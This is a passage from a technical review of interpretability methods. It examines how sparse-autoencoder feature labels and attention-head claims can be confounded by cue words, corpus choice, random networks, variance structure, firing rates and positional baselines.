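The active and inactive passages in a test can also differ in ways unrelated to language. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 features. In active passages, the software marks tokens on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak in that passage. In inactive passages, it bases the number of marks on the average count of all active tokens, including weakly active ones. Inactive passages therefore averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for active passages.

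One rule was given the number of marks the negatives had and rejected passages with that number. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the text, while the language models, which were given the labels, averaged 0.838. A second rule used only the marks and was not given that number. It scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of Gemma tests, the comparison between this rule and the language models was inconclusive.

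A token's position in a stored passage also helps predict whether the feature fires on it. The passages are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them have their peak activation on the ninth token. Predicting a high activation there and zero everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

The labels may still be useful. When Chen removed the clues in the marks, one language model's scores stayed about the same, so that model may not have been using the clues. A preregistered test also did not show that the position of the peak changed which features ranked highest. On natural passages cut at random positions, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and the score from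 a shuffled label does not.

Detection scores also depend on the corpus. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two language models on ordinary web text, Wikipedia and computer code, among other sources. For one of the models, Apertus-8B, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores, while the type of SAE accounted for 11%. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a feature for programming should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, and this instability did not show in the average scores. When the researchers drew a new sample of active passages from the same corpus, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

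### Two corpora, or two kinds of position

A researcher who starts from a concept usually compares text that has it with text that doesn't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues applied this method to reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of worked-out reasoning, one on mathematics and one on general questions, and 1,000 from a general collection of web text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

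d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the main experiments, the top 100 features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But the reasoning texts also used words such as "wait" and "let" and phrases such as "we are given" more often, and in one collection they contained more mathematics, so a feature for any of these could rank highly.

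The same problem arises when researchers compare positions within one kind of sequence. To find features for genes, the developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, subtracted each SAE feature's average over non-coding positions from its average over protein-coding positions and kept the features with the largest differences. Coding DNA has a repeating three-base pattern and tends to contain more G and C than non-coding DNA, so a feature that responded only to G and C content could also have a large difference.

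*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated SAE features of Evo 2 on marked regions of the human genome. The features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations. In 26 of these, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.7. Doing better than raw activations is evidence that the SAE isolates the concept more cleanly, but because raw activations also reflect base composition, the features could still be responding only to composition.

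### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the concept

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour words over reasoning. They suppose that an activation vector on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. A sparse code then rebuilds h under a penalty λ on the total size of its entries. Even with a dictionary that contains all the right directions, the best code shrinks each entry by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue survives because all of its strength is in one entry, while g is divided into many small entries, most of which are set to zero.

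They prove that the expected energy (sum of squares) recovered from the spread-out part is at most

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.2. The code recovers the cue at 90% of its strength. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, the code recovers at most 48% of its energy, and with 900 directions, at most 0.3%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

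The theorem assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions while the cue has only one. If a language model represented reasoning along a single strong direction, then by the same argument an SAE should keep it. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments. It describes an idealised code and leaves out how SAEs learn.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

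In the insertion test, Ma and colleagues added a few of each candidate's strongest tokens to text without reasoning. They tried several methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words, and inserting pairs or triplets of adjacent tokens. For each feature, they took the method with the largest effect and computed Cohen's d between the edited and unedited texts. The last column of this table gives the range over the 14 main configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset.

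| Class | Effect of insertion | Number of the 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23 to 66 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6 to 16 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14 to 25 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 | 10 to 55 |

The first three classes together make up the 45% to 90% of candidates mentioned earlier. Eight more configurations, which used other models or other ways of ranking features, bring the total to 22 and widen the range to 43%–96%. The effects were much weaker in the two Gemma 2 models, where the average d was below 0.3.

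In the configuration with the most context-dependent features, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The inserted words could therefore produce very strong activations but did not fully reproduce the features' usual behaviour on reasoning.

This experiment shows that a feature is sensitive to a cue, but not that it ignores the concept. A feature that fired both on "wait" and on every change of plan, however worded, would still count as token-driven. The comparison with unedited text also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the passage. Inserting equally common tokens that have no association with the feature would help to separate the effect of the disruption from that of the cue.

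### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined the context-dependent features, sampling 20 where a configuration had more than that. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's strongest tokens and passages and asked it to guess what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is a text without reasoning that raises the feature above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples.
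- A false negative is a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but brings the activation below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, then judged whether the feature tracked reasoning. None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". None of the 126 features examined in the other eight configurations passed either.

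This is strong evidence against the simple label "reasoning" for these features. It is less clear how good a feature must be to pass, because a persistent search may find exceptions to almost any label. Workman and Krogh's test of five transfer RNAs raised a similar doubt about whether a strict null model could detect real structure. Running the same search on features already known to track a concept across different wordings would show how often it rejects good ones.

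Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrasting two corpora. They do not rule out features that respond to both the cue and the reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread across many features.

### When the word is the right label

Sometimes a unit does detect a word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons with one to five trigger tokens. Each trigger had to activate the neuron at least 95% of the time it appeared, and together the triggers had to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. OPT-66B, the largest model they studied, had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". Because the criteria cover both recall and precision, they support the label "the word *school*" in a way that a list of strongly activating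 examples can't.

SAE features that respond to only one word seem rare. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as single-token only if its strongest token stood well above the next and the same word filled at least 60% of the top 20 places. Only 364 features across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small met these criteria, and 91% of them were in the first layer. Looser criteria that also allowed fragments of words raised the number to 7,171.

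One word dominated the activations of each of the 364 features, and 64% of their automated labels contained that word. The rest did not, which suggests that the labelling process sometimes replaces a word with a broader concept. Features that respond to a family of words, or to a word in certain contexts, probably cause confusion more often, because there is no single word for a researcher to notice.

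### One word with two meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa separated the effects of words and meanings by comparing pairs of sentences. The two sentences could use "bank" in the same sense, use it in different senses, use two different words with the same meaning, or use unrelated words. For 407 ambiguous words, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were in each case. In all nine models, activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning.

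They summarise the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both same − both different)

If sharing a word adds F to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, then R = (F − M) / (F + M), and the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2. This assumes the two effects add up, which the data support. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. In the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, the word's share averaged about 73%.

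Part of the effect may arise because Ait Hou and Hwa recorded activations on the ambiguous word itself. In "the bank of the river", most of the models had not yet processed "river" at that point. The word's influence fell more steeply with depth in the two models that process text in both directions, which fits this explanation.

The result matters because a neuron that fires on both river banks and financial banks may simply respond to the word "bank". Researchers often treat such a neuron as evidence of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that 18% to 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words barely distinguished between the words' senses. This figure may overstate the share of word detectors, because a feature that fired on almost everything, like the one labelled "intensifying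 adjectives", would also fail to distinguish senses.

Some neurons, less than 1% of the total, did separate the senses of the same word. A classifier that used them identified the right sense 91% of the time, compared with 69% for randomly chosen neurons. This comparison favours the selected neurons because Ait Hou and Hwa chose them for this ability. On another dataset of 20 ambiguous words, the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons reached 89.8%, compared with 88.3% for all the neurons together. These tests compare different senses of the same word, so the word's identity can't explain the accuracy.

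### Giving every word a random label

A classifier trained on SAE features to identify prepositions may have found a grammatical category, or it may have memorised that "of" and "with" are prepositions. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, uses that label wherever the word appears, and retrains the classifier on these labels. A classifier that only memorises words should do about as well on the random labels as on the real ones.

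Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used this control with SAE features from LLaMA-3-8B in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. Accuracy was 0.88 for the real parts of speech and 0.54 for the random labels. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. A classifier trained on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token before the model has processed its context, also reached 0.88, so knowing the word was enough to match the accuracy of the SAE features. The random labels are probably harder to learn because words with similar embeddings tend to share a part of speech but not a random label. The control shows that the classifier does more than memorise arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show that the features use context.

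Activations from the model's 30th layer, without the SAE, reached 0.92, so context may add a few points. A stricter test would use only words that can be more than one part of speech, such as "drink" in "I drink" and "the drink". If each word appeared equally often in each use, a classifier given only the word would be right half the time.

Bondielli and colleagues also chose a small group of features for each part of speech, so that 95% of its tokens activated at least one feature in the group. In simple test sentences, these groups had an average recall of 94% but a precision of only 19%, because they also often fired on other parts of speech.

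### Features that respond after the words are gone

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs, which process one token at a time, with SAEs trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They inserted cue words to test whether the words were enough to activate a feature, and removed cue words while keeping the concept to test whether the words were necessary.

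The first step was a census of 1,000 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model read ten passages that strongly activated a feature, each from a different document. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. Only 17.2% of the ordinary SAE's features passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained to reconstruct the average activation of a chunk.

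The census addresses the right question but includes no inactive passages, so the judge can see whether a word appears in all ten examples but not whether the feature stays inactive on the same word elsewhere. Instructions can also push labels towards concepts. In a separate part of the study, the prompt for writing labels asked for a general pattern and told the model not to look for a trigger token, so a feature that responded to one word could still get a label that named a topic.

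Their test of reasoning features had a better background. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (changing a plan after meeting an obstacle), they chose one feature per SAE and fixed a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then used three sets of passages written by a language model:

- The original passages contained the reasoning, often with its usual cue words.
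- The cue-free passages kept the reasoning but used different wording.
- The cue-only passages kept some of the words but removed the reasoning.

The chunk-trained feature detected 66% of the cue-free passages about backtracking. The features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%, no better than the rate the threshold allowed on ordinary documents. One of these SAEs had the best results on the original passages, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning, but that success seems to have depended largely on cue words.

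Wang and colleagues also scored each SAE by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detected and the share of cue-only passages it rejected. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9% across all five kinds of reasoning. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would reject every cue-only passage. Three versions of an SAE trained on chunks and their neighbours scored between 59% and 64%, a modest improvement.

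The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues chose the cue words partly by looking at what activated the token-level SAEs. The rewriting removed those words from the cue-free passages and put them into the cue-only ones. The chunk-trained feature may have responded most strongly to other words, which stayed in the cue-free passages. Repeating the test without the words that most activate that feature would show how much of the 66% remains.

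A further experiment suggests that token-level SAEs still carry information beyond shared words when all their features are used together. The task was to find another passage from the same document, using only pairs of passages that shared at most 10% of their distinct words. The best token-level SAE placed the right passage among its top five candidates 64.1% of the time, and the best chunk-trained SAE did so 77.0% of the time. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' caution that many features together can carry information about a concept even when no single feature justifies its label.

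## What do random networks, random dictionaries and random directions test?

Random baselines test whether a high label score is evidence that an SAE has found something the language model learned. A researcher can keep the text and the labelling procedure the same but randomize the network's weights, the SAE's dictionary or a single direction in activation space. If the score barely changes, the original score isn't evidence that training produced the feature.

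### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then repeated the analysis on four altered versions of each model:

- In the fully randomised version, they re-drew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
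- In a partly randomised version, they kept the trained input embeddings and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions.
- The untrained version used the model's saved weights from before training began.
- The control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, so the model could not tell which words it was reading.

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network overlapped with those for the three networks with random weights, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed with model size.

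Random weights can produce features with good labels because they don't erase the identity of the words. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions, plus some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z records how strongly each is present, with most entries at zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Because z is unchanged, an SAE may still be able to find features that follow it, even though the directions are different. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure of their inputs and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing this structure matters more in transformers.

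The labels of these features can be misleading. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B has a label that begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", but it fires on the word "trainers" even in an advertisement for Asics shoes. The network had learned nothing about people or shoes, and the feature seems to respond to the word alone.

Defenders of SAEs reply that random networks yield mostly features of this kind, which fire on a single token and are the easiest to label. On this view, trained and random networks do have different features, and the score fails to detect the difference. Heap and colleagues' own data support this. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens:

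H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation across its strongest examples. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but tended to stay lower in the random ones. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with activation spread over many tokens tended to have poor labels, but the trained network had some such features with accurate labels.

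The reply is a convincing defence of SAEs, but it concedes that the average score is poor evidence of learning. Entropy is an imperfect substitute, because the feature described earlier that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have zero entropy even though it depends on context.

Random networks also differ in which properties of the trained network they preserve. On several other measures, the networks with re-drawn weights resembled the trained network more than the untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the re-drawn weights matched the scale of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher who compares a trained network with an untrained one may therefore find a difference that comes from the scale of the weights, not from anything more specific the network learned.

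### Significance against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a copy of BERT with random weights. Some components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the reviews' mood at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

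Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the first result. The classifier is harder to deal with, because a random network can preserve information about words, and words such as "awful" predict a review's mood. *The Dead Salmons* therefore proposes randomised networks as the null model. The researcher repeats the entire analysis on each randomised network, and the p-value depends on how many do at least as well as the trained network.

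The paper tested classifiers that predict parts of speech from BERT's layers, and compared them with classifiers applied to 100 random copies of BERT. Only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random copies. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the relevant quantity is how much the trained network adds.

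A third experiment used activations from Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance predicted) of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

The random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measures what the later layers contribute. If the researchers had re-drawn the embeddings too, the random networks would probably have done worse, and the difference would have included the knowledge of geography in the embeddings. Both comparisons test whether the network learned something, but a claim about a particular layer needs the version that keeps the trained embeddings.

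*The Dead Salmons* lists less drastic randomisations, such as re-drawing the weights in one block of layers, using a partly trained network, or rotating the activations at random. The choice has to suit the method. A linear classifier can do as well on rotated activations as on the originals, because it can rotate its own weights to match. Rotation therefore can't test whether a layer contains information, but it can test whether single neurons represent a concept better than arbitrary directions do.

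### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but can adjust them, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
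- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting features, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several measures. The interpretability score is the accuracy on a detection test with 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that do not. Sparse probing selects the feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as a profession, and measures how well that feature classifies other texts. For example, causal editing replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language.

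The headline results for the baselines and the trained SAEs were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This table gives more detail for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
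| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but did worse on probing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point r can be written as

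d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. Training can therefore choose u freely and give d a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. By comparison, even the best of 73,728 completely random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. This is correct, but partial alignment may be enough for good performance.

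The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for concept claims, because a label such as "legal text" describes when a feature fires, and both decoder baselines learn this from data. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. Random firing patterns were therefore less interpretable than learned ones, although some still received good labels.

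### How reliable are the small gaps?

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing and editing comparisons with three random seeds. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good, so the results are better described as "comparable" than "equal".

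*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran standard benchmarks five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to differ reliably. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. By this guide, the headline gap of 0.03 is reliable for interpretability but not for a single run of probing. A larger version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, had a threshold of only 0.004 and could probably show whether a probing gap of that size is reliable.

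For causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder beat the trained SAE by 0.008, which is above Chanin's threshold of 0.004. But that threshold doesn't account for differences between training runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, editing scores had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 across seeds, so an advantage of 0.008 is weak evidence that the soft-frozen decoder is better.

A benchmark can also give repeatable scores that don't measure an SAE's quality. Chanin found that two other common tests, which remove features and measure the effect on classifiers, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, at least when removing 500 features at a time. If a random dictionary matched a trained one on such a test, the test would more likely be at fault than the trained dictionary.

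### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

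The SAEs recovered mostly the directions that were active most often. Under the distribution used in the simulation, the most common 9% of directions should account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the directions. This could affect someone looking for a rare concept, though perhaps not someone studying a common one.

When every direction was equally likely to be active, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, another type of SAE, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, so unequal frequencies were not the only cause of poor recovery. TopK's success did not carry over to a real language model, where its frozen baselines again performed almost as well as the trained version. The simulation activated directions independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers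 evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Random directions and uneven variance

A smaller change is to replace one feature's direction with a random one. The simplest choice is an isotropic direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. This is a weak control because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the variance along a unit vector u is

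variance along u = uᵀΣu

The variance of activations along an isotropic random direction is, on average, the mean variance over all dimensions. A covariance-matched direction comes from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance Σ, rescaled to unit length, so it tends to point where activations vary most.

Suppose activations have 768 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along eight of them and 1 along the rest. An isotropic random direction has only about 1% of its squared length in the eight high-variance dimensions, compared with about half for a covariance-matched direction. Activation variance is therefore more than 20 times as large along the covariance-matched direction, on average. The network has learned to process activations that vary mainly along those eight dimensions, so its output may barely change after a step along most of the others. Almost any feature would then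 seem to have an unusually large effect compared with an isotropic control.

This problem affected a finding about SAE errors. An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, so replacing the activation with its reconstruction shifts it. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that this shift changed GPT-2's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as an isotropic random step of the same length. The errors seemed unusually harmful, and Gurnee called them pathological.

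*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the errors no longer looked pathological when compared with a better baseline. According to Daniel's (2024) online account of the experiments, the baseline takes the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, and moves the original activation in that direction. This changed predictions much more than an isotropic step did.

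An earlier baseline by Heimersheim also matched the covariance, but it moved each activation towards a random one. This subtracts part of the original activation, so it removes information as well as adding noise. The earlier baseline changed predictions more than the new one did, which makes it an unfair comparison for directions that don't remove the original activation.

With the new baseline, SAE errors generally had about the same effect as random steps. In layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same for most of the SAEs tested. In other layers, the errors were sometimes more harmful than the baseline and sometimes less, and Daniel does not explain why. The errors still damage the model's predictions, but these results weaken the claim that they do more damage than other changes of the same size that follow the covariance of real activations.

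The same correction matters for SAE features. Every type of feature Daniel tested changed GPT-2's predictions more than isotropic directions did. Some had larger effects than covariance-matched directions and others had smaller effects, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it allowed to fire at once. Features from sparser SAEs had larger effects, but Daniel points out that this may be because they lie closer to the high-variance directions.

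Matching the covariance is similar to preserving dinucleotide counts in the mRNA dispute. One preserves relationships between pairs of coordinates, the other between neighbouring bases, and both removed much of an apparent effect. Forsdyke's objection also has a parallel here, because if a network's learned features make its activations vary more along some directions, matching the covariance builds part of their influence into the null model. A feature that does no better than a covariance-matched direction may still be important to the network, but its effect is not unusual for a direction with that much variance.

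Covariance also leaves out much of the structure in activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, using the features' statistics and geometry. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler artificial ones did, but they lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where a small change barely affects the model's output. A baseline can therefore match many properties of individual features and still behave differently from real activations.

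### Matching on firing rate

When the controls are other features from the same SAE, they should fire about as often as the feature under test. A feature that fires often will appear in more passages of every kind. If it fires on a share r of tokens, independently of the text, the probability that it fires at least once in a 64-token passage is

1 − (1 − r)⁶⁴

This is about 9% for a feature that fires on 0.15% of tokens and 73% for one that fires on 2%. If the more active feature fires in 73% of apologies, that is therefore no evidence that it tracks apology. The result would look impressive next to a control that fires on 0.15% of tokens, but a control with the same firing rate as the feature would be expected to fire in about as many apologies.

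In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used matching on firing rate to check a claim about dominant features, which account for a large share of an SAE's total activation. They gave a language model a feature's label and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the correct order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

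Firing rate could explain this gap, because features that fire often may respond to more varied text and be harder to describe. A feature's average dominance is the product of two quantities:

average dominance = firing rate × average share of activation when it fires

Zhang and Wang therefore compared features with similar firing rates, using three limits on the gap between their frequency ranks. The dominant features still scored lower. Since firing rates were roughly equal, the remaining difference in dominance came mostly from each feature's share of the activation when it fires. The effect is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE types, but differences in firing rate don't seem to explain it.

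Matching on firing rate does not determine which label fits a feature. One feature might fire on every use of the word "pursuant" and another on a type of contract clause, which is closer to a legal concept, yet both could be active on one token in 10,000.

### A feature can be learned and still have the wrong label

Suppose a feature labelled "legal text" fires on "pursuant", "hereby" and "notwithstanding". A network with random weights and random embeddings would represent these words alike only by chance, so a feature that groups them is good evidence of learning. The feature might also score higher than features from a random dictionary, a covariance-matched direction and other features with the same firing rate. But if it fires just as often on these words in a comic novel as in a contract, the label is still wrong, and "formal words that lawyers use" would be better.

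A feature can also fail to beat the random network when its label is correct. The "trainers" feature came from an untrained network, but "the word *trainers*" may still describe it accurately. An identical feature in a trained network would fit that label equally well and score no higher than the random network's feature.

Each of these null models therefore leaves different questions untested:

| What the null model randomises | What a clear difference supports | What remains untested |
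|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Training changed the result | Whether the network learned the concept or only which words go together |
| SAE encoder or decoder | Learning that part of the SAE improved the score | Whether the language model itself relies on the same features |
| One direction, with covariance matched | The direction is unusual for its variance | Whether the feature's label fits |
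| The choice of feature, with firing rate matched | The result is not due to how often the feature fires | Whether a particular word or the concept makes it fire |

Choosing between "legal text" and "formal words that lawyers use" still requires a background of text with the same words.

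## What should an attention head be compared with?

Claims about attention heads usually concern pairs of tokens, such as a verb and its subject. The background should therefore consist of other token pairs that match the related pairs on anything else that could attract the head's attention.

Let α(i, j) be the weight a head gives token j when it processes token i, and let r(i) be the token related to i, such as the subject of a verb. The weights from each token add up to 1. Researchers mainly use two scores:

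attention share = average of α(i, r(i))

top-link accuracy = share of tokens i for which r(i) receives the largest weight

### High scores without the relation

An attention head can score well at finding determiners just by attending to the word a fixed distance away. In "The lawyer read a very long contract to the judge", three nouns have determiners. A head that always attends to the previous word finds the determiners of "lawyer" and "judge" but misses that of "contract", so its top-link accuracy is 67%. Choosing at random among the other nine words would give 11%. The head scores six times better than chance, even though it attends to the previous word regardless of what that word is.

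Some real heads behave much like this. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that four of BERT's 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five put more than half on the next one.

Word frequency can mislead in the same way. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that each of its translation models had a first-layer head that pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common words. Names and technical terms tend to be rare, so a researcher could easily mistake this head for one that tracks people or legal terms.

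The first token is a further problem because language models give it a lot of attention whatever its content (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks help models avoid mixing too much information between tokens. Oskin found in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B went to sinks, which here also included newlines and the other early tokens of each passage. In BERT's middle layers, over half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply.

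A sink can make a head seem to track a relation when it doesn't. In "Lawyers read contracts", the subject is the first word, so a head that always attends to the first word looks like a subject head. Researchers often exclude sinks for this reason, but rescaling the remaining weights can exaggerate weak attention. If a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink and 0.6% on the subject, rescaling makes it seem to put 60% on the subject. Researchers should therefore report how much attention they excluded.

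### The best fixed position

To account for distance, Clark and colleagues compared each head with the best fixed offset, a rule such as "always choose the next word". No rule based on distance alone can do better. Suppose a head chooses the token at distance d with probability q(d), regardless of the words, and the related token lies at distance d with probability p(d). The head's expected accuracy is then

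Σ q(d) p(d) ≤ max p(d)

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best fixed offset. A head that clearly beats it must be using something besides distance.

Voita and colleagues used the same baseline and called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the comparison with a larger version of BERT. This table shows some of the results:

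| Study | Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Clark and colleagues | Object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Voita and colleagues | Verb to its object | 78% | 41% |
| Voita and colleagues | Noun to its adjective | 74% | 72% |
| Htut and colleagues | Verb and object, either direction | 86.4% | 40.5% |
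| Htut and colleagues | Noun and adjective, either direction | 84.0% | 78.7% |

The evidence for object heads is strong in all three studies. The scores for adjectives are also high, but a rule that always picks the neighbouring word would achieve most of that accuracy.

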